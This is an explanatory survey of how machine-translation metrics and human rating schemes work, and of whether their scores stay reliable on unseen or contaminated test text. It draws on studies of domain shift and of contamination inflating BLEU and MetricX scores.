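# Whether automatic translation metrics can be trusted on text the models have not seen

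## How translation metrics are built and tested

An automatic translation metric is a program that gives a machine translation a numerical score for quality. People who know both languages are still more trusted judges, but hiring them is slow and expensive. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 computational linguistics conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. In such papers, metric scores are the main evidence that one translation model is better than another.

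Much of the text that researchers use for testing has been on the internet for years, often next to its translation, and large language models train on text from the internet. Researchers who suspect that a system has memorised a test set therefore use text that its training data is unlikely to contain, such as recent news, writing in rare languages or untranslated ancient works. However, developers built and checked the metrics on particular kinds of text in particular languages, so the scores may be less reliable on other kinds of text or in other languages. How much less reliable they are depends partly on what each metric computes.

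### Source, output and reference

A metric can use up to three texts: the source, the system's output, and a reference, which is a trusted translation of the same source. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), runs contests for both metrics and translation systems. Each entry in its test files contains a source passage (known in the field as a segment), the competing systems' outputs and, where one exists, a reference. Segments were usually one sentence long in older test sets but contain several sentences in recent ones.

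Reference translations vary in quality. WMT's files label each one as a human translation, machine output corrected by a person, or fully automatic output. According to WMT's overview of the 2026 task, that year's references were all of the last two kinds. Professional translations can also be poor. In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) had professional raters mark errors in a Chinese–English reference as they would in a system's output, and eleven of the fifteen systems scored better than the reference. The poor reference also lowered the metrics' agreement with the raters.

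### Counting shared words and characters

BLEU, an old metric still in wide use, counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and shrinks as the output gets shorter. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to match the reference. Users generally multiply the final score by 100.

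Suppose the reference reads "The committee rejected the proposal because it was too expensive", and a system correctly produces "The panel turned down the plan since it cost too much". Only four of its eleven words (the, the, it, too) occur in the reference, and none of its two-word runs do, so BLEU is 0. Versions that smooth away zeros would give it a few points. Another output, "The committee accepted the proposal because it was too expensive", reverses the decision. Its precisions for runs of one to four words are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 1/4, and the fourth root of that is 0.71, so this wrong translation scores 71. Defenders of BLEU usually argue that such accidents even out over a whole test set, and to a degree they do.

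chrF applies the same idea to characters. It compares runs of up to six characters and combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's runs that the output reproduces. A word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit, which helps in languages where one word takes many forms. "Turned down" still has very little in common with "rejected". BLEU and chrF are both string-based metrics.

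BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A pretrained language model turns each word or word piece in the output and the reference into a vector that reflects its context. The metric pairs each vector with the most similar one in the other text, measured by cosine similarity. It averages the similarities to compute precision and recall, which it also combines into a single score. Correct paraphrases score higher than they would with exact matching, but some incorrect ones can too, because words with opposite meanings appear in the same contexts and often have similar vectors.

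### How people rate translations

Researchers train newer metrics on human ratings and test all metrics against them. The simplest rating procedure is Direct Assessment (DA), in which a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. WMT has collected DA ratings, mostly from non-experts, for nearly 50 language pairs. According to *MetricX-24* (2024), a paper on one of Google's metrics, the raw scores are noisy because raters use the scale differently.

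Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires more of the rater. An expert marks each error in the text and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. The expert gives no overall grade. As *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) explains, a formula computes the score from the marks, so the score depends heavily on how errors are weighted. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. It resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems stayed, and found that a weight of 5 worked best.

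Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, who had specialists rate translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, add a critical severity with a weight of 25 and divide by length:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

A 200-word passage with two minor errors, one major error and one critical error has a penalty of 2 + 5 + 25 = 32. Since 32/200 × 100 = 16, the passage loses 16 points and scores 84. The critical error accounts for 12.5 of the lost points.

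Other studies calculate MQM scores differently, so a score of 84 is hard to interpret without knowing the weights. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) counts critical errors as major ones, reserves the weight of 25 for output too garbled to annotate, and adds up penalties without dividing by length. Under this scheme the same passage scores 12, and lower is better. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) gives a critical error a weight of 10, which in the formula above would raise the passage's score from 84 to 91.5. Short texts can score below zero, since one critical error with a weight of 25 deducts 125 points from a 20-word sentence. *LQM* (2026), a variant of MQM with categories from linguistics, sets the minimum score at zero for this or a similar reason.

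Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between DA and MQM. The rater marks errors as minor or major, without sorting them into categories, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) changed the procedure to show the rater several translations of the same document side by side. It also restricted scores to steps of five and defined each score band. For example, a translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, and one at 20 or below needs redoing from scratch.

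Professional translators rated English–Japanese translations from nine systems and one human, seeing either one or three at a time. They spent 53.7 seconds per segment with three translations on the screen and 77.8 seconds with one. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average when three were shown, compared with 20 when it was shown alone. Seeing a strong translation alongside another lowered the other's score by about half a point, too little to matter for most comparisons. WMT adopted this side-by-side method, called contrastive ESA, for 2026, with three outputs at a time. Still, 17 points is a large difference between two professionals rating the same translation, and this noise affects any metric trained on such ratings or tested against them.

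### Metrics that learn from ratings

A learned metric is a neural network that developers have trained to predict human ratings. COMET, in the basic version that Rei and colleagues describe, works in three steps. An encoder, which is a language model pretrained on many languages, processes the source, the output and the reference separately and produces a vector for each word piece. A pooling step then averages these into one vector per text: s for the source, h for the output (h for "hypothesis", the field's older word) and r for the reference. Finally, a small network receives the combination

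[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

and returns a single number. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the bars for absolute differences, so the network gets a direct account of where the output departs from the other two texts. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the number comes as close as possible, in mean squared error, to the rating that a person gave.

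Rei and colleagues did not include the source vector s as a separate input because it added almost nothing. Their intuition was that the most important information comes from the reference. This is relevant to scoring translations of a text that has no reference.

COMET-22, the most commonly used version of COMET, was trained on WMT's DA ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. Its scores fall roughly between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better translations. Google's MetricX gives lower scores to better translations. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) converted Gemma 3, an open language model, into an encoder and added a final layer that outputs a number. They trained it first on DA ratings and then on a mixture of DA and MQM. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because WMT's data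 has too few of these to train a metric to detect them. Earlier versions of MetricX gave scores from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), following MQM. The 2025 version has no upper limit, since a long passage can collect more than 25 penalty points.

Expert ratings are scarce. The MQM data available to Juraska and colleagues covered seven language pairs, six of which include English. For every other pair, the metric relies on the noisier DA ratings or on whatever the underlying language model transfers between languages.

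Some learned metrics can score a translation without a reference translation. They are called reference-free metrics, and the task is called quality estimation. CometKiwi encodes the output together with the source and was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. MetricX-25 accepts input with or without a reference because its training examples included both. Reference-free metrics can be used immediately on a text that nobody has translated, whereas BLEU and the usual form of COMET need a reference first.

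### Language models as judges

With a suitable prompt, a general language model can also rate translations without being trained to do so. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, includes such a prompt. The model must act as an impartial judge, list every error with a quotation, a severity and a category, and then score each criterion with a brief reason, all in a fixed format that another program can read. The prompt defines a minor error in nearly the same words as the contrastive ESA guidelines for human raters.

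The judge model can give a score itself, as in the Cohere prompt, or a formula can calculate one from the errors the model has marked. *MQM-APE* (2024) uses a formula with error weights of 1, 5 and 25 and a minimum score of −25, so the 200-word passage, with its 32 penalty points, would score −25. TransRubric, the judge that Tencent's translation team describes in *Hy-MT3* (2026), checks a translation against a list of criteria, marks the errors and gives a score from 0 to 100. Tencent averages the scores of two different language models. A judge of this kind can work with or without a reference.

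### Measuring agreement with people

Meta-evaluation means testing the metrics. Researchers have people rate translations from a pool of systems, run the metric on the same translations, and compare its scores with the human ratings. They commonly use three measures of agreement.

Pearson correlation asks how nearly the metric scores x and the human scores y lie on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

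Pearson's r is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 where there is no linear relation. It is sensitive to outliers, a known weakness for which *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites 2020 work by Mathur and colleagues. A single terrible system can push r close to 1 even when the metric orders the decent systems at random.

Kendall's tau ignores distances and looks only at order. For every pair of translations, the metric and the people either agree on which is better (a concordant pair) or disagree (a discordant pair), and

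τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric gets right. Leaving ties aside, it equals (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0 means 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. On English–German data from 2019, Rei and colleagues report a tau of 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for their best version of COMET, or 62 and 71 percent of pairs. WMT had already removed the harder pairs, those where the human scores differed by 25 points or less.

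Those figures are for single segments. A metric can also compare whole systems by averaging each system's scores over the test set, and the results at the two levels can differ. Here are invented scores for three systems on four passages.

| Passage | Human: A | Human: B | Human: C | Metric: A | Metric: B | Metric: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 92 | 78 | 60 |
| 2 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 76 | 84 | 80 |
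| 3 | 95 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| 4 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 84 | 82 |
| Average | 90 | 80 | 65 | 81.5 | 80 | 76 |

At the system level, the metric agrees closely with the raters. It ranks A above B above C, as they do, and the Pearson correlation between the two rows of averages is 0.99, although a high correlation is easy to get with only three points. On single passages, the metric does no better than chance. It orders all three pairs correctly in passage 1 but only one pair in each of the others, which gives six correct out of twelve and a tau of 0. Someone choosing a system could therefore rely on this metric, but an editor deciding which version of passage 3 to print could not.

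Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors in the same direction, for example when a metric gives one system's style a few extra points on every passage. High agreement on segments therefore does not guarantee high agreement on systems, as Freitag and colleagues found in their 2023 data.

Most newer measures refine these three. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) computes tau separately among the translations of each source segment and then averages the results, so a metric gets no credit for detecting that some passages are harder than others. In 2023, WMT replaced tau with a pairwise accuracy that also gives credit for predicting ties. For whole systems, it now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which compares metric scores and human ratings by how clearly they separate each pair of systems, so a near-tie counts for less than a clear win. For segments,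 *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, by DiIanni and Deutsch, proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson, a Pearson correlation over the score differences between translations of the same segment.

*Hy-MT3* repeats WMT's 2026 results for eight language pairs. On segments, measured by Pairwise Difference Pearson, chrF scored 0.601, COMET-22 0.610 and the reference-free CometKiwi 0.426. On systems, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, they scored 0.890, 0.862 and 0.724. The best language-model judges beat all three on both measures. The two measures use different scales, so a metric's segment score can't be compared with its system score. chrF, which counts matching character sequences, ordered the systems slightly better than COMET-22 did. In Freitag and colleagues' results from two years earlier, COMET-22 was well ahead, averaging 0.688 over all tasks to chrF's 0.608. A metric's results apply to the texts,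 languages and systems on which it was tested.

### Contamination, and what "unseen" refers to

Contamination is the presence of test material in the tested model's training data. A system trained on the published translation of a passage may reproduce it from memory, which can raise its score without making it a better translator. Zainaldin and colleagues ask whether language models translate ancient texts at all or repeat the English versions they trained on.

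An unseen corpus usually means a test corpus whose translations are absent, or very probably absent, from the translation system's training data. But a learned metric has training data too. COMET-22 learned from ratings of WMT translations from 2017 to 2019, so close agreement with the raters of those years would be weak evidence of its accuracy. For the same reason, Juraska and colleagues held out most of their 2024 ratings to test MetricX-25. A system can't copy a published English translation of a Greek drug recipe if none exists, but the recipe is also unlike anything in the training data of a metric that learned from ratings of modern text. This difference in kind between the text a metric was trained on and the text it has to score is called domain shift. Zainaldin and colleagues warn that under domain shift a learned metric may score fluent inventions above faithful translations.

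A language-model judge adds a third body of training data, and it is generally the one outsiders know least about. If that data includes a published translation of the test passage, the judge may have a reference even when the prompt supplies none, and its accuracy on famous texts could then overstate its accuracy on obscure ones. Whether a text is unseen therefore depends on the model. A newspaper article from this autumn can be new to the translation system, similar to the text COMET was trained on, and already in the training data of a judge released a few months later.

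## Three views on trusting metrics with unseen text

Someone who reads that a system scored well on a test set usually concludes that the system translates well. This assumes that people who know both languages would also rate these translations highly, and that the system would do about as well on text outside the test set. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

If the metric and the raters use the same scale, the two possible errors add up. Let M be the metric's average score on the test set, H_test the average human rating of the same translations, and H_other the average rating people would give the system's translations of whatever text the reader cares about. Then

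M − H_other = (M − H_test) + (H_test − H_other)

Contamination directly affects the difference between H_test and H_other. A system that has memorised the published translation of a passage will usually output a good translation, so the metric and the raters both correctly give it a high score. Suppose the metric gives 91 and the raters 92, but on new text the raters would give the same system 65. The metric is within a point of the raters on the test text, but its score is 26 points too high as a guide to new text. Hiring more raters to score the test translations would not reveal this gap.

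Now suppose the researchers switch to an unseen corpus that resembles the new text. The raters give the correct score, 65, but the metric gives 80. The test set now represents the new text, so the 15-point error comes from the metric. An unseen corpus therefore lets researchers generalize from the test set to other text that resembles it, but they still have to show that the metric matches the raters.

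Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, define the quality of a system S in a way that makes both inferences explicit:

μ = E[H(S(x))], with x drawn from X

Here X is a distribution of source texts, S(x) is the system's translation of text x, and H is a human rating of that translation. The quality μ is the average over unlimited ratings, which nobody can collect, so researchers draw a test set from X and use its average rating as an unbiased estimate of μ. Contamination undermines the sampling, because passages that a system trained on are not a random draw from the text it will translate later. Replacing H with a metric also generally makes the estimate of μ biased, even when the sampling is sound.

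Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to infer a rating from a metric's score once the corpus is clean. Few hold any of the following views in a pure form, and some have findings that support more than one.

### A clean test set is enough to compare systems

On the most permissive view, contamination was the main obstacle, and learned metrics are accurate enough to compare systems on an uncontaminated test set because errors on individual passages largely average out. Suppose a metric typically misses the human rating of a passage by 15 points, in either direction and independently from one passage to the next. Over 400 passages, its average will typically be off by 15/√400, or 0.75 points, and the difference between two systems' averages by about 1.1. Errors that affect all systems equally cancel in the comparison, so if strange vocabulary lowers every system's score by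 ten points, the ranking stays the same. A metric could become much less accurate on unfamiliar text and still rank the better system higher.

Averaging helps in practice. On one set of Chinese–English translations in *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), a study of how to evaluate non-literal translation, COMET ordered 93.3 percent of system pairs correctly but only 63.7 percent of pairs of single translations. The benefit was smaller from English into Chinese, where COMET ordered 82.2 percent of system pairs correctly and BLEU 91.1 percent. These system-level percentages all fit a total of 45 pairs, the number that ten systems produce, so COMET got four fewer pairs right than BLEU.

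Human evaluation also relies on a sample, and a small sample can be less reliable than a metric. Wei and Jia studied 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019, with about 1,300 to 5,600 human ratings per system. They estimated by resampling that even evaluations of this size pick the wrong system in about 5 percent of pairs. When there were few ratings or the two systems were nearly equal in quality, some metrics did better than the raters. Wei and Jia also describe two systems in WMT's 2020 contest for which the human evaluation contradicted most of the metrics, but a second round of human evaluation agreed with the metrics.

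Defenders of metrics can also point to languages outside the tuning data. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) found that the learned metrics COMET and MetricX, neither of which was trained on Esperanto ratings, agreed with human rankings better than BLEU and chrF++ did. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a manual check of four European language pairs that metrics "correlate rather well with human judgment". A plausible reason is transfer from the multilingual language model inside each learned metric. WMT also tests metrics every year on the new documents it gives to translation systems, so the metrics' good record does not come only from old test sets. However, those documents are mostly of familiar kinds, such as the news, social media and spoken dialogue that WMT listed for 2026.

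The main weakness of the argument is that averaging does not remove bias. Wei and Jia split each metric's mistakes into parts due to the limited test set, noise in the human ratings, and bias. BERTScore, the best of the five metrics they tested on translation, ordered 10.2 percent of system pairs differently from the human ranking, and bias accounted for 8.6 of those 10.2 points. For BLEU, bias accounted for 12.7 of 14.1 points. Newer metrics are more accurate, but a larger test set would not correct their biases either and would make a wrong ranking look more certain.

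### Text that is new to the system is often new to the metric

Sceptics think that using clean text, meaning text no translation system has trained on, makes the metrics less reliable. To find it, researchers turn to company archives, rare languages or neglected genres, which also differ from the text the metrics learned from (domain shift). A cleaner corpus may therefore make test results a better guide to how a system translates other text, but make the metrics' scores a worse guide to human ratings.

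The clearest evidence comes from *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), which used log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The researchers chose these partly because private company data could not have leaked into the language models that serve as judges. The entries are short and full of abbreviations and jargon. On single passages, the metrics often agreed with an annotator almost as well as another annotator did, but individual annotators overlook errors, and this noise can hide a metric's faults. Once the researchers reduced the noise, agreement on the plant logs reached 0.96 between annotators, but only 0.78 to 0.83 between metrics and people.

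Schmidt and colleagues also describe two kinds of error that affect the averaging argument differently. Metrics underestimated quality by up to 0.37 points on a normalised scale, which would leave the ranking intact if it affected every system equally. They were also sometimes biased towards open-source translation systems, which can change the ranking however many passages the test contains. The effects were strongest for metrics fine-tuned on human ratings. Language-model judges were less affected, so the sceptics' argument applies less to them.

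The earlier paper *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and Currey, 2024) reported a substantial drop in accuracy for fine-tuned metrics on biomedical text. Schmidt and colleagues warn that this result is sensitive to an imbalance in the ratings, and that earlier studies changed the annotators or the translation systems along with the domain. They kept both fixed, so their study is better evidence that the text itself caused the problem.

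Metrics can even reverse the human ranking. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared several ways of translating internet memes from Russian into English, including letting the system translate unaided and giving it an analysis of the meme first. Three neural reference-free metrics, all among the strongest in recent WMT evaluations, tended to rank unaided translation near the top and translation with the analysis near the bottom. Human evaluators ranked the two in the opposite order. The metrics gave higher scores to wording close to the source, but the analysis was meant to help the system replace such wording with something that works in English. Still, memes are an extreme case, and the study compared only a few translation conditions.

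Zainaldin and colleagues, whose unseen text was an ancient Greek work on drugs, likewise conclude that no automated metric should be trusted in isolation.

Some metric biases have nothing to do with unfamiliar text. A translation system can generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. Quality-estimation re-ranking picks the candidate with the highest score from a reference-free metric. Minimum Bayes Risk decoding picks the candidate most similar on average to the others, often using a learned metric to measure similarity. Either method can raise a system's scores more than it improves the translations, particularly if the evaluation uses the same metric or a closely related one. For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its metric-based ranking might favour systems using these methods, and said that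 the human ranking would replace it. For 2026, WMT decided to publish no preliminary metric-based ranking and to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for ordinary new text, such as this morning's news, than for private plant logs or ancient drug recipes. How much less reliable a metric is on unseen text probably depends on why the models have not seen it.

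### Trust depends on the case

Other researchers think there is no general answer, because whether a metric can be trusted depends on how much the translations differ in quality, what decision the scores will inform, and how well the scores match human ratings of the same corpus.

The importance of spread follows from how correlation works. Suppose that a metric's score equals the true quality of a translation plus an independent random error. If quality has standard deviation σ_q and the error has standard deviation σ_e, the correlation between score and quality is

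r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the metric's error is 10 points, the correlation is 0.93 on a corpus where quality varies widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. It falls to 0.45 where nearly all the translations are good and the standard deviation is 5 points, even though the metric's errors are the same size. A correlation from one corpus is therefore a poor guide to another with a different spread, and as Zainaldin and colleagues point out, the spread is rarely known in advance.

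How accurate a metric must be depends on the decision it is used for. A developer choosing between two systems can average scores over many passages, but an editor choosing between two versions of one passage cannot. A historian looking for the worst pages in a large archive needs less accuracy than either, as long as very bad translations reliably score below decent ones.

A local check compares the metric's scores with human ratings on a small sample of the corpus. Schmidt and colleagues recommend judging the result against how well the raters agree with each other, since an agreement of 0.8 between metric and raters is excellent if two raters reach only 0.8 but mediocre if they reach 0.96. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) combine a few human ratings with many metric scores in a single estimate, so that the metric reduces the amount of human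 evaluation needed instead of replacing it.

One objection to small checks is that they are noisy. Suppose the difference between two systems' human ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points from passage to passage. With 100 rated passages, the average difference has a standard error of 25/√100, or 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm a two-point lead. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 625 passages. Wei and Jia show that when two systems are close, even a perfect annotator would need to rate a prohibitive number of translations. For a rare language, there may be hardly anyone qualified to rate translations, which is often why researchers turned to a metric. A small check is much better at exposing large failures, such as a metric that gives ordinary scores to translations that raters find unusable.

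### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about matters of fact:

- How much does contamination raise a system's scores, and does it change which system ranks higher?
- Can researchers outside the company that built a system show that a corpus is absent from its training data?
- On unfamiliar text, does agreement between metrics and people fall further than agreement among people?
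- Do a metric's errors on such text affect all systems equally, or do they favour some systems over others?
- Can any metric still rank translations when all of them are good?
- How much accuracy does a metric lose when there is no human reference?
- How many human ratings does it take to discover that a metric is misleading?

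## What contamination does to translation scores

Outsiders can rarely measure how much contamination has raised a released system's score, because there is no copy of the system trained without the test set. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained one version with the test set and one without. Their results are the most direct evidence on how large the effect is and whether it can make a worse system look better.

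### One model, trained with and without the test set

The researchers trained two language models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and one with 8 billion. They trained both on the same 325 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 60 percent of this text was English, 35 percent was in other languages, and 5 percent was passages paired with their translations.

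To get an uncontaminated baseline, the researchers first searched the training data for the test passages. They looked for shared runs of eight tokens and extended each match as far as possible in both directions. If the longest match covered more than 70 percent of a passage's source or reference, they counted the passage as contaminated. About 10 percent of the test examples failed this check, although nobody had put them in the training data on purpose. Usually only the source or the reference had leaked. Where both had, the text was mostly common internet text, such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy." They deleted all the contaminated examples from the test sets and then trained the baseline.

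To make a contaminated version, they went back to a saved checkpoint of the baseline, replaced a small part of the remaining training data with test examples, and continued training from there. This cost less than half as much as training every model from scratch. It also meant that the two versions shared their starting point and nearly all their data, so a difference between them was probably due to the inserted examples. The researchers varied three things:

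- **Content:** the source alone, the reference alone, or both together in the format used at test time.
- **Timing:** 30, 60 or 90 percent of the way through training, or spread evenly between 30 and 90 percent.
- **Frequency:** 1, 10 or 100 copies.

The inserted examples came from WMT's 2023 test set. The 2024 test set stayed out of the training data and served as a control.

### How far the scores rose

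Inserting source and reference together raised BLEU on the 2023 set no matter when or how often they were inserted. The largest gain was about 9 points for the small model and 30 for the large one, and the large model gained 2.5 times as much on average. For example, inserting 100 copies late in training raised the large model's English–German score from 31.0 to 47.6.

Gains of this size can reverse the ranking of two models. On the 2023 English–Russian test, the clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 15.4 BLEU, while the 1-billion-parameter model scored 19.2 after 100 copies of the test were added late in its training. On the 2024 test, which neither model had seen, the larger model led by 13.2 to 12.2. This is the clearest reversal in the published tables. In most other language pairs, the contaminated small model came close to the clean large one but did not pass it.

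### Memorising the answers or learning to translate

The inserted examples are professional translations, and a model that trains on good translations may simply get better at translating. In that case the higher score would be deserved. The 2024 test set can separate the two explanations, because a better translator should do better on that set too, whereas memorised answers help only on the set they came from. Let B be the baseline's score and C the contaminated model's, with the year of the test set as a subscript. The part of the gain that does not carry over is

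inflation = (C₂₀₂₃ − B₂₀₂₃) − (C₂₀₂₄ − B₂₀₂₄)

In the English–German example, the model gained 16.6 points on the 2023 test and 2.1 on the 2024 test, so the inflation is 14.5 points. Across the conditions Kocyigit and colleagues tried, the average gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated set than on the clean one.

The scores in their appendix show how this changes as the number of copies grows. The table below averages the BLEU gains for four language pairs (English into German, Russian and Ukrainian, and Czech into Ukrainian) after late insertion of source and reference together.

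| Copies | 1B model, 2023 set | 1B model, 2024 set | 8B model, 2023 set | 8B model, 2024 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 16.0 | 2.7 |

After a single copy, most of the gain also appears on the clean set, so most of it looks like real improvement. Going from 1 copy to 100 multiplies the large model's gain on the contaminated set by almost seven but less than doubles its gain on the clean set. The extra copies mainly helped the models with the copied examples and did little for their translation in general.

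The small differences in the first row are weak evidence. Each condition was trained only once, with one random starting point and one ordering of the data, and scores for individual language pairs varied between checkpoints. As the researchers acknowledge, a BLEU point also doesn't represent the same amount of quality at every score level, so subtracting gains on two tests gives only an approximate comparison. The gap at 100 copies is far too large for these problems to explain.

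Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with mathematics problems by changing the test instead of using a new one. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, they put up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition problems into the training data of small language models. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped at around 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them.

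### Why a learned metric does not solve the problem

Memorisation can easily inflate BLEU, since a recited reference matches itself word for word. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore also scored the 2023 translations with MetricX, which depends less on exact wording and so might be less affected. Lower MetricX scores are better. Averaged over the 13 language pairs in their appendix, the clean 8-billion model scored 5.8. One copy of the test set late in training lowered this to 5.0, and 100 copies lowered it to 3.6. With 100 copies, the small model's score fell from 8.8 to 7.2. In English–Russian, the contaminated small model again scored slightly better than the clean large model, at 4.80 against 4.93.

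The two model sizes differ less on MetricX than on BLEU, which the researchers attribute to MetricX's limited scale. More importantly, they report MetricX only for the contaminated set. Without a clean control, we can't separate memorisation from learning in the MetricX figures as we can in the BLEU figures. If MetricX follows the same pattern as BLEU, most of the improvement at 100 copies is memorisation.

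When a system reproduces a professional translation from its training data, a high MetricX score may be accurate, because such a translation is usually good. It is a mistake to use that score to predict how well the system will translate other text, and switching to a different metric would not correct this.

In a smaller study, *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026) found higher scores on leaked text with another learned metric, COMET-22. They tried to reproduce a reported 61.5 BLEU for translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German and got 37.0 with the released model. They then found that 16 of the 50 test references also occurred in the training data. Across five models, COMET-22 averaged 0.87 to 0.92 on those 16 passages and 0.62 to 0.68 on the other 34. BLEU was 29 to 47 points higher on the 16 leaked passages.

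These gaps probably overstate the effect of contamination. Thirteen of the 16 leaked passages are short medical formulas such as "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), which occurs 87 times in the training data, and a model could well get a two-word formula right without memorising the test. When Toutou and colleagues continued training one model without any sentences from the documents used in the test, its BLEU on the leaked passages fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. However, that model had already trained on the excluded documents, and half of the leaked references still occurred elsewhere in its data. The experiment with inserted copies avoids this problem by comparing scores on the same passages with and without contamination.

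### When the effect is small

Published translations don't always appear next to their originals, so training data may contain only the source or only the reference. In experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, one side alone was mostly not enough to inflate scores. With 100 copies of the source alone late in training, the large model's BLEU changed by between −1.9 and +1.7 points, depending on the language pair. With the reference alone, the change was between −0.5 and +3.4 points, and with both together it was between +4.9 and +22.2.

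Keeping the source and the reference apart in the training data only partly protects against inflated scores. When the researchers inserted them as separate documents at different points in training, scores rose more than with the reference alone, but less than with a matched pair. The large model benefited more than the small one from the separated texts. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that memorised references also help a model in translation directions that never leaked.

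The effect also depends on when the copies are inserted. In German–English, inserting 100 copies early in training produced a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Late insertion produced a lower peak but a higher final score. Spreading the copies throughout training raised the final score the most. This is also the most realistic case, since developers generally shuffle their data.

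Models forget contaminated examples if they train on enough other text afterwards. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied this with multiple-choice questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* A small model that had seen questions 144 times lost its advantage on them after clean training equal to five times the amount suggested by the "Chinchilla" rule, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and still found a statistically significant effect from the 144 copies, but suggests that the groups of questions may have been unequal to begin with.

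In the comparison between the two model sizes, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 41 tokens per parameter and the 1-billion model on 325, so the larger one had much less training for its size. Bordt and colleagues found that contamination helps larger models more when the amount of data is fixed, but saw no clear trend when data and model grew together. The factor of 2.5 therefore can't simply be extended to much larger commercial systems, which also train on much more text.

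The effect of contamination seems to depend on the test set's share of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens with the same inserted texts, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less of the inserted text. Meta's Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 46 times as many as the translation experiment used. If relative frequency were all that mattered, a test set would need about 46 copies in Llama 3's data to equal one copy in that experiment, and about 4,600 to equal a hundred. A larger model probably needs fewer, but nobody has run the translation experiment at that scale.

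For some rare languages, contamination had no measurable effect. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted test passages in Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, which they had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data. Even after 100 copies, the large model scored below 2 BLEU on each. It apparently had to be trained on some other text in a language before leaked answers could help it. In languages with enough other training data, the models gained more when translating out of English, where they were weaker, than into English. A commercial model trained on a modest amount of Yoruba may well have enough for leaked answers to raise its score, so these results don't show that rare languages are safe from contamination.

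### Signs of contamination in released models

In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 32 publicly downloadable models. They took FLORES, a public test set of English sentences translated into many other languages, and picked 200 sentences with several names in them. A language model replaced the named people, places and organisations with ones from a particular country, keeping the sentence structure, and a person who knew the country and both languages checked the result. They did this for 27 combinations of language and place, then had every model translate the original and altered versions into English.

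Most models' BLEU scores changed by less than 2 points in either direction, and the average change was a drop of half a point. Two models dropped by more than 8 points. The ranking of the 32 models hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the two versions averaged about 0.9 and was never below 0.80.

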